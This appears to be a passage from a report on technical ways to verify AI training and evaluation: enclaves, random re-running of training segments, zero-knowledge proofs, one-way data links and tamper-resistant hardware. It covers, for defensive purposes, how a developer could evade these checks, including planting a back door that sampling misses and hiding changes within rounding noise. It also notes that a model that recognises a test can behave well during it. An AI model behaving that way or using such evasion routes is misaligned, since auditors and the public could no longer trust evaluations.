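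Enclaves slow computing by less than 5%, according to Nvidia's figures. Trask and colleagues think the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces a research agreement between OpenMined and the US government's AI testing center, then called CAISI. Anthropic has studied enclaves as a way to protect its weights and its users' data, so companies may develop the technology for their own reasons.

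Researchers have found flaws in many attestation and proof schemes. The 2024 pilot paper counters that past flaws helped enclaves mature.

### Re-running part of a training record

A company can also show that it trained a model as declared by letting a verifier repeat randomly chosen parts of the training. During training, the company saves checkpoints and gives the verifier a hash of each one, along with hashes of the data it used. These hashes are a *commitment*, because the company can't change the record later without changing them. The verifier chooses which segments to re-run only after receiving the hashes, because a company that knew the choice beforehand could be honest in those segments alone.

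Suppose a company divides its training into 500 equal segments and misreports 10 of them. If the verifier re-runs 5 at random, the chance of missing all 10 is:

(490/500) × (489/499) × (488/498) × (487/497) × (486/496) ≈ 0.90

The verifier therefore has about a 10% chance of finding a misreported segment. Re-running 100 segments raises this to about 90% and takes a fifth of the original computation.

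Re-running a fifth of a 10^26-operation training run would still keep 1,000 chips busy for about 19 months, assuming, as in earlier examples, that each chip achieves 40% of 10^15 operations a second. Using shorter segments would reduce the computing needed. If the company divided the same training into 50,000 segments and misreported 1,000 of them, still 2%, re-running 100 segments would find at least one misreported segment about 87% of the time. That would take only 0.2% of the original computing, or about six days on 1,000 chips. However, shorter segments require storing more checkpoints. A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model, with everything needed to resume training, might take 14 terabytes, so 50,000 would take 700 petabytes.

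Random checks are weakest against small changes. If the company misreports only one of 500 segments, re-running 100 has a 20% chance of finding it. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that a few pieces of data can be enough to plant a back door, so a check that samples the training could easily miss the back door.

Repeating a training run honestly doesn't always give the same result, either. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two complete training runs from different random starting points produce different, equally valid models. Repeating a few steps from a saved starting point should give nearly the same result, but chips round their results, and adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding. If a verifier allows for these differences, a cheat can hide small changes within them.

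Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn removed the differences by fixing the order of every calculation. They trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters on 48 H100s for about 28 days. Anyone can repeat a step of that training on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same numbers. Donaghy and colleagues estimate that their method takes about five times as long as ordinary training, but this leaves out the time spent computing hashes. Their figures imply that with hashes at every step, as in the actual run, training took nearly seven times as long.

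They also published all the training data and regular checkpoints, which a company with secrets wouldn't do. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to keep both private. The company trains the model normally while committing to hashes, and small blocks of the work are later repeated inside an enclave, so the main training doesn't have to run there.

Recording the training can add fairly little overhead. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that signs a record of each training step and re-runs a random sample. For a model with about 2 billion parameters, it added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory used. The practical version assumes that the trainer can't copy or alter the hidden software that signs the record. That assumption may be good enough for a research leaderboard, but a government that controls the computers could put far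 more effort into copying or altering the software.

Checking can take longer than recording. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model in 363 seconds and spending about 145 seconds, or 40% of the training time, on a random check that repeated 34 steps. A single random draw doesn't establish how often the method would catch cheating. Baker and colleagues also consider detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-runs an open problem. They want checks between rivals to run on small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure, because otherwise the re-run could leak the training methods or produce a false result.

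### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews how this works for language models. The company first commits to the model's weights, then turns the calculation into a very large set of equations. The verifier tests these at random points the company can't predict.

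A few random tests are enough because of a simple fact about polynomials, the kind of equation these proofs use. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can have the same value at no more than *d* points. Suppose *d* is a million and the verifier picks a point from 2^255 possible values. The chance that a false polynomial matches the true one there is:

10^6 / 2^255 ≈ 2 × 10^−71

The verifier needs to trust only the mathematics and the software that implements it, not a chip manufacturer. Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one takes far longer because the company has to account for every intermediate number in the calculation.

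For a model with 13 billion parameters, one system needs about 13 minutes to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). A model normally makes a new pass for each token it writes. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that proving every pass for a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days. Newer systems prove the whole answer at once, at 86 to 174 tokens a minute, but for models with only 124 million to 270 million parameters.

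Xia and colleagues also list a vendor's claim of 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100, which would be fast enough for a live chatbot. The claim comes from a company blog post that was not peer-reviewed. If others can reproduce it, proofs of everyday use could become practical much sooner than the other results suggest.

Training is harder to prove. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, one system takes two to four minutes to prove a single step of a low-compute form of fine-tuning, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself takes.

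*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of the computation needed to prove training by proving a test result instead. The company commits to the finished model, the auditor then chooses the questions, and the company proves what score the model got. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The company can't tune the model to the questions after committing to it, but it does see them, so the auditor needs new questions for the next model. The proof also uses a copy of the model with its numbers rounded to integers, so an auditor would have to confirm that this copy behaves like the one customers use.

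Some faster methods offer weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a full proof for a 7-billion-parameter model, which took 388 seconds, with a method that takes milliseconds but doesn't rest on cryptographic assumptions alone. The faster method might suit routine monitoring, with full proofs used for a few disputed answers.

### Data links that carry only evidence

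Monitoring equipment inside a data center has to send its findings out without giving the inspectors a way in. A one-way link, or data diode, physically enforces this restriction. In a typical design, an optical fiber has a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other, so nothing can travel back. Nuclear power plants use such links to send out readings without exposing their control systems to outside commands.

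The company still has to worry about leaks in the permitted direction. Suppose the link carries only one 32-byte hash a second. A monitoring device rigged to send stolen data in place of the hashes could send only about 2.8 megabytes a day. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take almost 1,000 years. But a short description of a valuable training method could leak within a day, so the company would still want to inspect the device.

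*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that could produce these hashes. It would copy the traffic on every connection between a data center and the outside world, but send the verifier only hashes. The original data would later go to a secure cluster, where the verifier could test it without reading it. Both sides would have to trust the device or be able to monitor it. One well-equipped device could handle several connections, but the system would have to cover every connection.

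A company could still try to hide messages in the timing or wording of ordinary traffic. Devices at the edge of a data center also don't directly prevent hidden work inside it, although they make it harder to get the results out. Other devices between the chips could record the calculations. Baker and colleagues think such devices could be fitted to existing chips, but nobody yet has a reliable way to confirm from the intercepted data that a cluster ran only the declared work.

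### Hardware that enforces agreed rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would add enforcement to monitoring. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting an AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor that can monitor everything going in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys on both chips and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

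The second processor can check whether the chip followed agreed rules and sign a statement that it did. For example, it could block any model that isn't on an approved list, or stop a training job when it reaches a limit. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the processor needs a reliable clock for rules that depend on time. The design can also work with an AI chip that the verifier doesn't trust, which would help if the United States and China each used their own chips.

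Both sides still have to trust the enclosure, the second processor and whoever can change its rules. Governments will probably find it hardest to agree on who can change the rules, because that party could switch off a rival's chips.

False alarms would also be expensive. If 100,000 enclosures each had a one-in-1,000 chance a year of destroying a chip by mistake, they would destroy about 100 chips a year, worth $3 million at $30,000 each. Erasing only the keys would be cheaper, but inspectors would have to visit before the chips could rejoin the system.

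### How far the tests are from frontier scale

Trask and colleagues say that frontier models are growing beyond trillions of parameters. The table compares the experiments with a model of one trillion parameters and a training run of 10^26 operations. The last column extrapolates from the published results, assuming they scale in proportion to the size of the job.

| Method | Scale in the experiment | What frontier scale would take |
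|---|---|---|
| Confidential testing in an enclave | One H100 | At least 13 H100s to hold the weights, at one byte per parameter |
| Training that anyone can repeat exactly | 1.61 billion parameters | Roughly 25,000 times as much computing |
| Signed training record with random re-runs | About 2 billion parameters | A model 500 times as large |
| Zero-knowledge proof of one pass | 13 billion parameters, 13 minutes | About 17 hours |
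| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Up to 13 billion parameters, 1,000 times slower than training | About 79 years on 100,000 chips, for a run that takes 29 days |

The gap for enclaves looks the easiest to close. Companies already run large models across many chips, but the connections between the chips would need encryption, and the timing of messages could leak information. Proving a whole frontier training run is far out of reach. Proving only a random 0.2% of the steps would be much more practical, though it would still take about twice the computing of the original training and, as usual with random checks, could miss small changes.

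### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof can show that a stated model ran a stated program and produced a stated result. It doesn't show that the model is safe or that the test was any good. If the questions are too easy, a proof of the score only shows how the model did on easy questions. A model that recognizes that it is being tested can behave well throughout the test, and the proof will still be valid.

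Knowing what data went into a model doesn't reveal everything the model learned, so Donaghy and colleagues are too optimistic when they argue that a complete, repeatable training record lets an auditor know which biases a model may have. A proof about declared work also doesn't reveal unregistered chips or a hidden data center.

Keeping test questions secret can make bad tests harder to notice, because neither the company nor the public can check the questions for mistakes. The evaluator should therefore have an independent expert review the questions and the scoring before the test.

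### Pilots of the higher levels

Brundage and colleagues recommend that leading companies pilot AAL-3 methods first and AAL-4 methods later. By December 2026, outsiders had tried parts of both. METR's work inside Anthropic tests the kind of access an AAL-3 auditor needs, although it lacks compute accounting. The Gemini test used hardware attestation, an AAL-4 method, but only for a short evaluation of one small model with a cooperating company.

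A more demanding pilot could have a company train a small model while keeping a signed record of every step. As in the proposed exercise with swapped chips, a separate team would secretly alter some segments, and the auditors would try to find them by re-running segments at random. It would be much better to find weaknesses this way, on a 2-billion-parameter model, than after two governments had signed an agreement.
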